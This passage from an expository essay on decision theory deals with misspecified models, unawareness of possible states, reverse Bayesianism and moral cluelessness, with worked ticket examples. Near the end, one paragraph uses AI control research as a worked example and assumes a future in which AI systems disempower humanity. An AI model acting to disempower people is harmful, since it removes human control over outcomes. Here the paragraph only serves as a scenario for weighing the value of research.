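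Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call this attitude misspecification neutrality. A neutral agent chooses f over g whenever f has the higher expected utility under every structured model. The agent with λ = 2 is not neutral, because it prefers a sure 0.45 to the ticket, which has an expected utility of 0.5 under its only model. But if relative entropy is the distance, this agent still finds a bet on one event at least as good as the same bet on another whenever every structured model makes the first event at least as likely.

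It seems reasonable to trust a rough model with a small bet but not with one's house, so I would not count the loss of independence heavily against the criterion. Keeping the independence axiom has significant drawbacks for anyone who believes their models are approximations.

### A prior over models that are all wrong

Caution is the axiom that makes the agent use the lowest of its multiplier values. Without caution, it can combine them in other ways. The Bayesian version gives each structured model a weight μ(q) and, in its simplest form, averages:

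V(f) = Σ μ(q) · [multiplier value of f under q], summed over the models q in Q.

With equal weights on 0.2 and 0.6 and λ = 5, the ticket is worth 0.380, compared with 0.40 under ordinary Bayesian model averaging. The two rules converge as λ grows. A second parameter can express doubt about the weights. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* shows that if the two kinds of doubt are equally strong and utility depends only on the outcome, the agent needs only the averaged prediction. Here, applying the multiplier criterion to the average success chance of 0.40 gives 0.376. A statistician could therefore average the models as usual, and the decision maker could allow for error afterwards.

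A prior normally gives the probability that each model is correct, but this agent may think that none is. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues therefore reinterpret the weight μ(q) as the agent's belief that q is the best-fitting model, the one closest to the truth. If exactly one model fits best, the weights again refer to mutually exclusive alternatives, one of which must hold.

This gives the prior a sensible interpretation, but it doesn't justify Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies each model's weight by the probability of the data if that model is correct, which is not the probability of the data if the model is only the closest. True chances of 0.5 and 0.7 both make 0.6 the closest model, but they give the data different probabilities. The axioms also don't deal with learning. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues work through an investment problem in which the investor commits to a complete plan at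 the start. They acknowledge that they chose this form to avoid questions of dynamic consistency, the questions on which the maxmin rule did worst.

### What fixes λ

An observer who knows an agent's utility and all its choices can infer λ, but someone who wants advice on how to choose has no such choices to infer it from. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* compares the axioms' failure to supply λ to a familiar gap in the theory of risk, where the axioms do not supply a utility function. The agent also cannot simply copy λ from another problem, because λ is measured in units of utility and its effect depends on the stakes.

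Hansen and Sargent usually calibrate λ by the probability of a detection error. The agent picks a trial value of λ, finds the distribution that nature would choose, and calculates how often a statistical test on the available data would confuse that distribution with the reference model. If the test would almost never confuse them, the agent would already have noticed such an error, so it should raise λ. Analysts often require an error probability of at least 10 or 20 per cent.

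When two models are equally probable beforehand and either mistake would be equally bad, the best test is to pick the model that makes the data more probable. The table gives this test's error rate in the ticket problem, averaged over the two cases where one or the other model generates the data.

| λ | Success chances to tell apart | Error after 100 rounds | Error after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
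| 5 | 0.50 and 0.45 | 31% | 6% |
| 2 | 0.50 and 0.38 | 11% | below 0.01% |

If the agent requires at least 10 per cent, the lowest λ it can use is about 2 after 100 rounds and about 6 after 1,000. An agent that uses this lowest λ refuses the ticket after 100 rounds and buys it after 1,000, when the ticket is worth about 0.48. This is attractive because more data should leave less room for doubt.

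The 10 per cent is still a convention that does not follow from the axioms. The method also measures how hard an error would have been to notice, not how probable the error is. And it relies on the future resembling the past, so if the ticket's chance of success falls tomorrow, a thousand earlier rounds will not have shown it. Giacomo Lanzani has since studied agents whose λ depends on how well their models fit the evidence.

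### Outcomes that every model rules out

At any λ, the criterion fails to account for the error of wrongly giving a state probability zero in every structured model. Suppose the agent's list includes a third state, in which the ticket's holder loses 100, but every structured model gives that state probability zero. Under every structured model, this ticket equals, with probability one, an otherwise identical ticket that pays 0 in the third state. By objective Q-coherence, the agent must be indifferent between them, and with a reference chance of 0.5 and λ = 5 it values both at 0.475.

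The condition behind this is absolute continuity. A distribution p is absolutely continuous with respect to q if every event with probability zero under q also has probability zero under p. When p violates the condition, its relative entropy from q is infinite, so nature never chooses it. The axioms lead to the same restriction for the other distances they allow. As λ approaches zero, the ticket's value falls towards 0 rather than −100, because nature can still only shift probability among outcomes with positive probability under the reference model.

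If the loss in fact occurs in 1 per cent of rounds and success in 50 per cent, the ticket's expected value is 0.50 − 1.00 = −0.50. The agent with λ = 5 buys it anyway and averages 0.95 less per round than it would with the sure payment. It considered every distribution over the states and allowed for its model being wrong, but its axioms still made it treat the loss as impossible because the model gave the loss probability zero.

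With several structured models, only a unanimous zero has this effect. In their 2021 draft, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues define absolute continuity with respect to a whole set, which excludes an event only if all the models in the set give it probability zero. The earlier remedy of giving every listed outcome some small probability therefore needs only one model, but the results depend heavily on how small the probability is:

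| Probability of losing 100 in the reference model | Expected utility of the ticket | Value with λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5000 | 0.475 |
| one in a trillion | 0.5000 | 0.472 |
| one in a billion | 0.5000 | −1.66 |
| one in a million | 0.4999 | −30.9 |

The exponential in the formula multiplies the probability of the loss by e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the agent buys the ticket if that probability is one in a trillion but would pay to avoid it if it is one in a billion. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart for a ticket like this. The remedy makes the agent take the loss into account, but its choice then depends on a nearly arbitrary number.

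Another option is to drop the axiom. As Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note, the theorem then permits distances that assign a finite penalty to outcomes the models rule out. One example is five times the sum of squared differences between the probabilities, under which the ticket is worth −92.5. The agent then behaves almost as if the loss were certain, and the axioms offer no obvious middle course between this and ignoring the loss.

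Absolute continuity is also more restrictive in problems that never end. Over any finite number of rounds, models with success chances of 0.5 and 0.4 both give every sequence of results a positive probability. Over infinitely many rounds, the first model gives probability zero to a long-run success rate of 0.4, and the second gives it probability one. The relative entropy of the second model with respect to the first is then infinite, so an agent that uses undiscounted relative entropy could not consider even this modest error. Hansen and Sargent avoid this by discounting the relative entropy of longer histories. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total is about 2.0.

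### Doubting a correct belief in a game

Formenti applies the criterion to games that members of large populations play repeatedly against anonymous opponents. In a Nash equilibrium, every action players use is a best response to a correct belief about what the others do. In a self-confirming equilibrium, the belief can be wrong as long as the player's own observations do not contradict it. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore also self-confirming when players maximise expected utility. Formenti shows that a Nash equilibrium may not be self-confirming when players doubt their beliefs.

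The counterexample contains the ticket problem. The first player chooses between H, which pays 1 if the opponent plays L and 0 if the opponent plays R, and T, which always pays 0.5. The second player earns 1 by playing L against H or R against T, and 0 otherwise. There is a Nash equilibrium in which half of each population plays each action, since H and T then both pay 0.5 on average.

Suppose the players observe everything, so their only admissible belief is the correct one. Formenti uses the squared difference between two probabilities as the distance. The first player then values H at 0.25, because nature lowers the chance of L from 0.5 to 0, which adds a penalty of 0.25. T is still worth 0.5, so no first player will choose H and the equilibrium no longer holds. Relative entropy has the same effect at any finite λ, since it also makes an uncertain payoff that averages 0.5 worth less than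 a certain 0.5.

Formenti therefore defines a robust Nash equilibrium, in which every action in use is optimal under the doubting criterion when the reference belief is correct. Such an equilibrium always exists if the distance is continuous or is relative entropy. In one robust equilibrium of this game, half of the first population plays H and three quarters of the second plays L. Players in the first population earn 0.75 on average from H and 0.50 from T, so those who choose T lose an average of 0.25 a round by distrusting a correct model. Neither group has a reason to switch, because doubt lowers the value they assign to H to exactly 0.5. Further observation won't change this, since their belief about the opponents is already correct.

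A pure-strategy equilibrium can remain an equilibrium however much the players doubt their models. If the first player always plays H and the opponent always plays L, the first player's reference belief gives R probability zero. Under relative entropy, or any other distance that requires absolute continuity, nature cannot move any probability to R. H is therefore worth 1 however low λ is, and a first player who doubts every model is still certain that the opponent will play L.

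## Formal models of agents that lack some states

An agent that doubts all its models can still only shift probability among the outcomes on its list. The buyer who never suspects the debt of 10 doesn't have that outcome on the list at all. Economists who tried to model such a buyer in the 1990s found it hard even to describe what the buyer knows.

Theorists first had to distinguish an unforeseen event from one with probability zero. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, suggest observing how a person reacts to an uninformative remark, such as telling a ticket buyer that ticket holders might or might not end up in debt. A buyer who had already ruled out debt learns nothing from this, but one who had never thought of it may decide not to buy. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, adds that someone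 who gives an event probability zero would willingly bet all their wealth against it, whereas someone unaware of the event acts as if neither it nor its opposite mattered.

### Why a single list of states is not enough

Economists usually model knowledge with a set Ω of states. In each state, the agent considers certain states possible, and it knows an event E if E holds in all of them. Let K(E) be the set of states in which the agent knows E.

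*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) uses an example about Sherlock Holmes and Watson to illustrate the difficulty of modeling unawareness. There are three possible states: a human intruder, at whom the dog would bark; a canine intruder, at whom the cat would howl; and no intruder. The night is silent. Holmes infers that nobody came, but Watson still considers all three states possible. He doesn't know that there was a human intruder, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know it. Several economists had treated this second lack of knowledge as the mark of unawareness. But Watson considers a human intruder possible, which is odd for someone who has supposedly never thought of one.

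Dekel and colleagues show that the oddity is general. They ask three things of unawareness:

- Plausibility: an agent that is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that it does not know E.
- KU introspection: the agent never knows that it is unaware of E in particular, though it may know that it is unaware of something.
- AU introspection: an agent that is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

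Let U(E) be the set of states in which the agent is unaware of E, and let ¬ stand for "not". Then

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)) = ¬K(Ω).

Let U(E) be the event that the agent is unaware of E, and K(E) the event that it knows E. AU introspection gives U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)), and plausibility, applied to the event U(E), gives U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))). By KU introspection, K(U(E)) is empty, so ¬K(U(E)) is Ω, the event that holds in every state. An agent that is unaware of E therefore does not know Ω. But the usual model includes necessitation, the assumption that the agent always knows Ω, so U(E) is empty for every E and the agent is never unaware of anything.

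The obvious way to avoid this result is to give up necessitation, and Dekel and colleagues construct a three-state example that satisfies their conditions without it. They reject the example because it violates a weaker requirement, that someone who is aware of rain should at least know that rain implies rain. In a standard model, whether an agent knows a statement depends only on the states in which the statement is true. "Rain implies rain" and "the agent does not know that it is unaware of the debt" are both true in every state, so an agent that knows one also knows the other. The proof above shows that an agent unaware of the debt cannot know the second statement, so it cannot know the first either. With the weaker requirement added, an agent that is unaware of anything is therefore unaware of everything and knows nothing.

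Two papers challenge this result. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that necessitation can't refute the standard model, because an unaware agent's knowledge violates necessitation anyway, and proposes a revised version that allows for unawareness. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and concedes that standard models may be inadequate for one, but finds no reason to think they are inadequate for the other two. Both papers concern how to formalize a theory of knowledge, and on any of these accounts the ticket buyer's list still lacks the debt.

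Dekel and colleagues trace the trouble to using states to describe the world both as the analyst sees it and as the agent sees it. The ticket problem keeps these two descriptions separate, since the reader knows about the debt and the buyer doesn't. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, build this separation into a general model with several state spaces. Some spaces have a richer vocabulary than others, and each state in a richer space corresponds to a less detailed state in a poorer one. Their model satisfies all the conditions on unawareness proposed by then.

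### Acts with several possible outcomes in one state

Separating the two lists does not tell the agent how to choose. An agent that knows its list is too coarse can at least admit that an act may have more than one outcome in a given state. Ghirardato (2001), in *Coping with ignorance*, models choice this way. In the ticket problem, the agent might see this:

| State | Ticket | Sure payment |
|---|---|---|
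| Success | 1 | 0.45 |
| Failure | 0 or −10 | 0.45 |

The agent can't say what separates a harmless failure from a ruinous one. In Ghirardato's model it satisfies Savage's axioms, adapted to acts of this kind, and it values a set of outcomes somewhere between the best and the worst of them. An act f is then worth

Σ μ(s) · [α · (lowest utility in f(s)) + (1 − α) · (highest utility in f(s))], summed over the states s,

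where μ(s) is the probability of state s and α, which may differ between sets of outcomes, measures pessimism. If success has probability 0.6, the ticket is worth 0.6 − 4α, and the agent buys only if α is below 0.0375. Its true value of 0.10 corresponds to an α of 0.125, because one failure in eight brings the debt.

This agent's beliefs about outcomes are non-additive because it gives a weight of 0.4 to "0 or −10" but no weight to either outcome alone. Ghirardato calls this kind of measure a belief function. A fully pessimistic agent, with α equal to 1, values the ticket at −3.4, as would a maxmin agent whose credal set contained every way of dividing the 0.4 between the two outcomes. An agent can therefore obey the sure-thing principle over the states it perceives and still appear averse to Knightian uncertainty to someone who sees only its bets on outcomes.

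This gives a reason for using one credal set instead of another, which Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms do not. The set reflects the gaps in the agent's description of the world. *Understanding the nonadditive probability decision model* (Mukerji, 1996) reaches a similar conclusion for a decision maker who knows that their foresight is incomplete. Their beliefs are non-additive, and if they are also cautious, they may maximise Choquet expected utility, an average that uses non-additive weights. Mukerji justifies this by "procedural rationality", meaning roughly that the rule is a sensible way to cope with a limited understanding of the problem.

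The justification needs an agent that can list the possible outcomes even when it can't describe their causes. Suppose the buyer suspects that a failure may have hidden costs, but imagines a loss of at most 0.3. Even a fully pessimistic buyer then values the ticket at 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48, and so buys it and earns 0.10 a round. Svetlova and van Elst make a related point in their review *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics* (2014). They place Ghirardato and Mukerji among the theorists who treat ignorance as an unknown probability over a given list of states, and they argue that only an incomplete list can represent surprises. This is a little unfair to Ghirardato and Mukerji, who each start from a decision maker who distrusts the list. But once the agent has written down its sets of outcomes, the remaining problem is one of ambiguity.

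Dekel and colleagues also point out, and Ghirardato acknowledges, that the theory takes the sets of outcomes as given and that nobody has shown how to recover them from a person's choices. The theory may therefore have no testable implications. In the working-paper version of *Coping With Ignorance*, Ghirardato (1995) argues that the agent comes to resemble Savage's as its perception gets finer. This argument also assumes that the perception is faithful to reality.

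The decision theorist Peter Fishburn had suggested making the list of states complete by counting every possible combination of payoffs as a state. In the ticket problem, each state would be a pair of numbers, the ticket's payoff followed by the alternative's, so the list would include (−10, 0.45) even if nobody had thought of a debt. But as Dekel and colleagues point out, Savage's theorem would then require the agent to rank every function from such combinations to payoffs, including vast numbers of acts that nobody could offer it. The list also provides no evidence about the probability of any pair, and an agent that admits every probability distribution over the pairs has no basis for preferring the ticket to anything.

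### Keeping the old odds

Other theorists ask what an agent should believe once it has discovered a new state. Bayes' rule gives no answer, because it can only redistribute probability among states that already have some. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that the discovery should leave the relative probabilities of the old states alone. For any two old events A and B with positive probability,

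new P(A) / new P(B) = old P(A) / old P(B).

Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.6 to success and 0.4 to failure, then discovers that the issuer may cancel the ticket and pay nothing. If it assigns cancellation a probability of 0.2, it scales the other two down by a fifth, to 0.48 and 0.32, which keeps their ratio at 1.5. If the agent later learns that the issuer did not cancel, Bayes' rule returns the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. The first change is called reverse Bayesianism because Bayes' rule undoes it.

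Karni and Vierø derive the rule from axioms that link preferences before and after the discovery. One of them, invariant risk preferences, requires the agent to rank lotteries with known odds the same way whichever acts are under consideration. The rule fixes the relative probabilities of the states the agent already knew, but it does not determine the 0.20 that the agent gives to cancellation. With that probability, the ticket is worth 0.48 and the agent still buys it, but it would refuse if it had given cancellation more than 0.25.

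In an earlier version of the article, Karni and Vierø distinguish two kinds of discovery. New consequences and new acts enlarge the agent's world, while new links between known acts and known consequences lead the agent to accept as possible some events it had considered impossible. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later allowed a discovery to eliminate old states as well.

The debt example shows why the kind of discovery matters. Debt can only follow failure, so discovering it splits the old failure state in two. If the agent gives failure with debt a probability of 0.05, success stays at 0.6 and failure without debt gets 0.35. If the agent instead adds debt as a third state alongside success and failure, again at 0.05, success falls to 0.57 and failure to 0.38. Both calculations preserve the old 3:2 ratio of success to failure, but "failure" includes the debt state in the first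 and excludes it in the second.

Schipper counts the philosophers Anna Mahtani, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson among the rule's critics, and Mahtani's counterexample relies on this ambiguity. You are staying in a flat that Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there, and you hear someone singing in the shower. Suppose you give probability 0.6 to Bob and 0.4 to the landlord. As far as you know, Bob is the only tenant, so "a tenant is singing" also has probability 0.6. Then you realize there might be another tenant. If you give that person 0.20 and keep the odds between Bob and the landlord the same, Bob gets 0.48 and the landlord 0.32. But now the probability that a tenant is singing is 0.68, and the odds of a tenant against the landlord have risen from 1.5 to about 2.1. You can preserve both ratios only by giving the other tenant zero probability.

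A defender can reply that the rule applies to states, not to every description of them, and that "Bob" is the description to keep. That may well be right here, but it doesn't follow from the rule. Deciding which old events the discovery leaves unchanged requires a judgement about the world.

Steele and Stefánsson go further and argue that the odds between old events should sometimes change, even when it is clear what the old events are. In one of their cases, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. A third person then suggests that they may be planning your surprise party. This should make an affair less probable relative to their simply being good friends, although you had already considered both possibilities. On this view, reverse Bayesianism holds only when the new possibility doesn't affect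 how the old ones compare, which an agent has to judge case by case.

### Evidence that nobody foresaw

Agents often discover a new possibility and receive evidence about it at the same time. In *Unforeseen Evidence*, Piermont (2021) imagines a patient who assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 to diseases A, B and C. His doctor then tells him that C has two variants and that the patient's tests rule out the second. The patient had never considered variants, so he has no prior probability for what he has just learned.

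Under Piermont's rule, extended Bayesianism, the agent first extends its old probabilities to the new distinctions, without changing any of the old totals, and then applies Bayes' rule. If the patient divides C equally, each variant gets 1/8. Ruling out the second variant then leaves A, B and C with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The odds of A against B stay at 2:1 because the evidence is consistent with both, while the odds of A against C rise from 2:1 to 4:1 because the evidence rules out part of C.

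The equal division is the patient's own choice. If he had given nearly all of C to the excluded variant, A would have ended up near 2/3, and if he had given it almost nothing, A would have stayed near 1/2. The old beliefs therefore still confine the answer to a fairly narrow range in this example, but they don't when the evidence rules out part of every possibility the agent had considered. Suppose the ticket buyer learns that tickets come from two print runs, which it had never distinguished, and that its own ticket is from the second. Success and failure are each possible in either run. Extended Bayesianism then allows the agent to move from 0.6 to any probability between 0 and 1, as long as whatever had probability zero keeps it.

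Piermont regards this freedom as appropriate and compares such evidence to a paradigm shift. This seems correct as a description of what consistency demands. But it means that in the cases where unawareness does the most damage, an agent can satisfy every constraint and still believe almost anything about the ticket.

Schipper shows that when an agent becomes aware of a new distinction, even a slight doubt about its prior can change the odds it gives to events it already knew about. In his model, the agent gives weights to several priors and acts on the one with the greatest weight. For example, the agent might give 0.99 to a prior with even odds on some event and 0.01 to a prior under which the event has probability 2/3. It then becomes aware of a distinction that splits each old state in two. If it sees a hundred ways of extending the first prior and spreads the 0.99 equally over them,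 each gets 0.0099. If it sees only one way of extending the second, that extension keeps the full 0.01 and now has the greatest weight. The agent moves from even odds to two to one on the event, although the total weight on each original prior hasn't changed.

Schipper offers this either as a criticism of reverse Bayesianism or as a generalisation of it, suited to experiences and ideas that make a person rethink everything. The example works better as a criticism of relying on the single most probable model, and Bayesian averaging has an advantage here. The reversal depends on how finely the agent happens to divide the new possibilities, and it could not happen to an agent that averages over its priors, which would put the event at about 0.502 before and after.

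### A state for "something I have not thought of"

All these rules apply after the discovery. An agent that expects surprises might prepare for them by adding a catch-all state that stands for whatever it has failed to imagine. Karni and Vierø (2016) give axioms under which an agent assigns a probability to discovering an unknown consequence and a utility to that consequence, even though the agent can't imagine it and it may not exist.

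Suppose the ticket is worth 0.5 if nothing unforeseen happens, the catch-all has probability 0.05, and it affects only the ticket. Let v be the utility of the unknown outcome. The ticket is better than the sure payment if

0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × v > 0.45,

which holds if v is above −0.5. The threshold moves quickly with the probability of the catch-all:

| Probability of the catch-all | The agent buys if v is above |
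|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.5 |
| 0.05 | −0.5 |
| 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 |

The choice depends on v, which the agent cannot estimate because it has no description of the outcome. Karni and Vierø's axioms let an observer infer v from a person's choices. If someone is indifferent between the ticket and the payment at 0.05, their v is −0.5. But as with the penalty λ in the last section, this does not help a person decide what to choose. Some philosophers conclude that unawareness leaves such acts incomparable.

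Bordley (1993), in *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities for Modelling Unforeseen Events*, tried to supply the missing number. Most analysts ignore unforeseen events, which is harmless if such an event would be equally good or bad whatever the agent does, since it then drops out of the comparison between acts. Bordley thinks this assumption is often inadequate, because an unforeseen event may closely resemble a foreseen one. He suggests setting an act's utility in an unforeseen event to the average of its utilities in the foreseen events that the unforeseen one most resembles. Then v is 0 if the unforeseen event resembles failure, and 0.5 if it resembles success and failure equally. The agent buys the ticket in both cases.

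This rule is sensible for mild surprises. However, an average of foreseen utilities can never be lower than the worst of them, so the rule can't represent the possibility of owing 10 when a person has only thought of winning 1 or 0. Bordley's more durable point is that a person who fears any bet may have a hidden catch can rationally refuse to bet either for or against an event. This person may be maximising expected utility with a catch-all state on the list, although the behaviour looks like ambiguity aversion.

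There has been more progress on the probability of the catch-all than on its utility. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, a paper he revised in 2025, considers an agent that samples objects it can't name in advance. It can still form beliefs about whether the next object will be new. Under conditions that include treating the order of discoveries as irrelevant, these beliefs follow a rule that statisticians developed for the discovery of species. After T draws that have produced k different objects,

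P(next object is new) = (α · k + θ) / (T + θ),

and an object that has appeared n times has probability (n − α) / (T + θ). The parameter θ expresses how much novelty the agent expects at the outset, and α (unrelated to Ghirardato's) how much past novelty raises its expectation of more. The rule satisfies reverse Bayesianism, since drawing a new object leaves the counts of the old ones as they were.

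Setting α = 0 and θ = 1 gives a rule that goes back to Augustus De Morgan in 1838. Under this rule, an agent that has seen 19 rounds of successes and failures gives a new outcome a probability of 1/20, the 0.05 used above. With α = 0.5, the same history gives 0.10, and the agent buys only if v is above 0. Both parameters describe the agent's attitude, so two agents with the same evidence can disagree. The rule also assumes that every draw comes about in a similar way. After a thousand ordinary rounds, De Morgan's version gives a new outcome a probability of about 0.001, and the agent buys unless it thinks the unknown outcome is worse than about −50. This is reasonable if the tickets stay the same, but the thousand rounds are weak evidence about a new issuer's terms.

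The economist David Kreps looked instead for signs that a person expects the unforeseen. As Dekel and colleagues describe it, someone who suspects that their list of possible states is incomplete will want to keep their options open, and Kreps derives a set of subjective states from this preference for flexibility. His set is not unique, but Dekel and colleagues later obtained a unique one by adding lotteries. The approach assumes that people correctly anticipate how good each option may turn out to be, even when they can't say why. But a buyer who has no idea that a ticket could cost 10 has less reason to wait. Dekel and colleagues also note that the field had no counterpart to Ellsberg's urn, a simple choice that would show where Savage's theory fails even after it is adapted to unforeseen events.

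Once the agent discovers the debt, it can describe the outcome but has hardly any evidence of how often it occurs. Adam Dominiak and Gerelt Tserenjigmid (2022) model an agent that maximises expected utility before a discovery and may follow the maxmin rule after it. The old states keep their relative probabilities, while the new ones can be ambiguous. Suppose the buyer still gives success a probability of 0.6 but now puts the chance of the debt between 0.01 and 0.10. The ticket's expected utility then ranges from 0.50 down to −0.40, so the agent refuses it. It will buy again only if experience brings the upper limit below 0.015, which should not happen while the true frequency is 0.05. In this case the maxmin rule protects the agent well once it learns of the debt.

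## Arguments over whether unawareness leaves any choice justified

A ticket buyer who discovers the debt of 10 can start estimating how often it arises. Some philosophers ask what a person should do if they expect to keep missing such possibilities indefinitely. These philosophers mostly consider an impartial altruist, who wants to do as much good as possible and gives everyone's welfare equal weight, however distant in space or time. Every eventual effect of an act matters to this altruist, who can foresee only a few of them.

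### Cluelessness

Philosophers call this predicament cluelessness, and Hilary Greaves distinguished two forms of it in 2016. In simple cluelessness, she held, the unforeseen effects of an act and its alternative cancel out in expectation. Driving to work instead of walking, for example, slightly delays other people, which changes who meets whom and which children are eventually born. One of those children may become a tyrant, but a future tyrant is just as likely to be born if you walk. In complex cluelessness, some reasons suggest that the unforeseen effects favour one act, others suggest that they favour the alternative, and it is unclear how to weigh them. Malaria nets save children's lives, for example, but they may also alter the size of a population for centuries, with good and bad results.

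*Maximal Cluelessness*, by the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen, combines complex cluelessness with imprecise beliefs. It represents a donor's beliefs as a set of probability distributions and applies maximality, a rule that permits an act unless some alternative is better under every distribution in the set. If the set reflects how little anyone knows about the distant future, some distributions favour a malaria charity and others favour a charity that grants wishes to sick children, so the donor may give to either. An indifferent donor would switch charities if the other became slightly better, but these distributions would still disagree after such a small improvement.

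### DiGiovanni's argument

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that unawareness makes impartial altruists clueless about practically everything they do. He uses "unawareness" more broadly than the models of the last section do. It covers possibilities that nobody has thought of, and also those that people can describe only roughly, such as "humanity settles other planets". DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, divides the argument into three premises:

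- Normative: to be justified in preferring act A to act B on impartial grounds, a person must in some sense expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
- Conceptual: if the person's understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, they have no argument for expecting A's value to be higher than B's, lower or equal. They should not assign precise expected values, and they should not always force themselves to make a "best guess" about which act is better.
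- Empirical: our understanding of the consequences of any two acts is in fact that coarse.

DiGiovanni concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any act to any other on impartial grounds. He allows for other reasons to act, such as honesty and compassion. In a later comment he was more cautious, saying that we are "probably" clueless about every pair of acts at present, and that much more evidence and better concepts might change this.

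DiGiovanni argues that precise values would be arbitrary. Under ordinary uncertainty, a person can say exactly which outcomes they are trading off, even if the probabilities are hard to judge. He thinks unawareness prevents this, so nothing in the person's evidence or principles favours one number over many others. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill see less of a difference, arguing that in both cases we lack information about what may happen and can still make trade-offs. DiGiovanni's point has some force, because an altruist cares about what happens to each individual, and a phrase like "humanity settles other planets" leaves nearly all of that open.

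### Two overlapping values

In place of expected value, DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, proposes unawareness-inclusive expected value, or UEV. The agent lists the possibilities it is aware of and adds a catch-all for the rest. It divides each one into more specific versions w and gives each version a value v(w). Since it can't say how likely the versions are, it keeps a set P of distributions over them. The UEV of an act f is the set of expected values that these distributions produce:

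UEV(f) = { Σ p(w | f) · v(w), summed over the versions w, for each p in P }.

DiGiovanni then compares acts by the unanimity rule, with P as the set of distributions.

Suppose the ticket has a known success chance of 0.6, and the agent also cares about what happens after the round. It can describe the later effects of its choice only as a good turn worth 0.5 or a bad turn worth −0.5. Its distributions give the bad turn probabilities ranging from 0.2 to 0.8, so the expected value of the later effects ranges from −0.3 to 0.3. Including these effects, the ticket is worth between 0.30 and 0.90, and the sure payment between 0.15 and 0.75.

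The overlap alone does not make the two options incomparable. If their later effects are the same, the ticket is ahead by 0.15 under every distribution. If the effects can differ, the distributions disagree:

| Bad turn after the ticket | Bad turn after the payment | Ticket | Payment | Ticket's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.75 | −0.45 |
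| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

More computing does not settle the matter, because a simulation of a billion rounds would take the 0.8 and 0.2 as inputs and only reproduce these figures to more decimal places. Dividing the bad turn into ten kinds helps only if the agent knows something about how likely each kind is. DiGiovanni makes the same point about attempts to divide the future into exhaustive categories. The number of categories grows exponentially with the number of features considered, so ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 categories, and each still needs its own catch-all. New information can help if it is substantial enough. For example, if the agent learned that the ticket's later effects were worth exactly 0.1, the ticket would be worth 0.70, which is still inside the payment's range.

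A maxmin agent compares the lowest estimates, 0.30 and 0.15, and buys the ticket. An agent that averages the extreme distributions with equal weights compares 0.60 with 0.45 and also buys. The lack of a ranking therefore comes from maximality as much as from unawareness. DiGiovanni rejects averaging because the weights would bring back the arbitrary precision that the set was meant to avoid. That objection doesn't apply to the maxmin rule, but someone who wants to do the most good overall has no obvious reason to choose by the lowest estimate.

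### How coarse is our understanding?

The argument depends mostly on its empirical premise. DiGiovanni supports it partly with the history of attempts to improve the distant future, in which people have repeatedly found considerations that reversed their view of an act. Greaves and MacAskill themselves give the example of someone in the Middle Ages who, wanting to benefit later generations, might have backed the violent spread of Christianity and never considered the benefits of science. DiGiovanni adds that the considerations we think of are probably a biased sample. People who like to act may think more readily of reasons why an intervention helps, while some kinds of risk aversion make the dangers more noticeable, and nobody knows which bias is stronger.

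His worked example is research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if their goals conflict with ours. He distinguishes four long-run futures. In three of them, power lies with AIs that have disempowered humanity, with benevolent humans, or with malevolent humans, and the fourth is a catch-all for anything else. In one calculation, the research lowers the probability of the AI future by two percentage points and raises that of the benevolent human future by one. The AI future has a value of 0.7. The net value of the research is +0.0058 if the benevolent human future has a value of 2.0, but −0.0122 if that future has a value of only 0.2. In another calculation, the research lowers the probability of the AI future by 0.2 percentage points. Its net value is +0.0010 if all of that probability goes to the benevolent human future, but −0.0003 if four fifths of it goes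 to the catch-all, which has a value of −0.2 in this case.

DiGiovanni says he made these numbers up, because his point is that the evidence doesn't narrow them further. The example shows how easily the sign can change, but not that his ranges are reasonable. If the other figures in the first calculation stay fixed, the research is worth doing whenever the benevolent human future is worth more than about 1.42, so anyone who can defend a lower limit of 1.5 can conclude that it is worth doing. Greaves and MacAskill think the evidence supports limits of this kind. They doubt that any reasonable set of distributions includes one under which work on AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100 in expectation. DiGiovanni replies that they underestimate how such work could backfire.

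A common response is that unknown effects cancel out, since we don't know whether they are good or bad. DiGiovanni answers that discovering a new possibility should change our view of the possibilities we are still missing, which would break the symmetry. This isn't enough by itself, because an even chance of heads is a reasonable estimate for a coin of unknown bias even though the first toss will change it. His stronger argument is that we have already made many discoveries, and that they suggest different revisions. When a commenter, Robi Rahman, proposed updating in whatever direction the new information indicates, DiGiovanni replied that it indicates several directions and that their overall effect is ambiguous.

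### The competition of 2026

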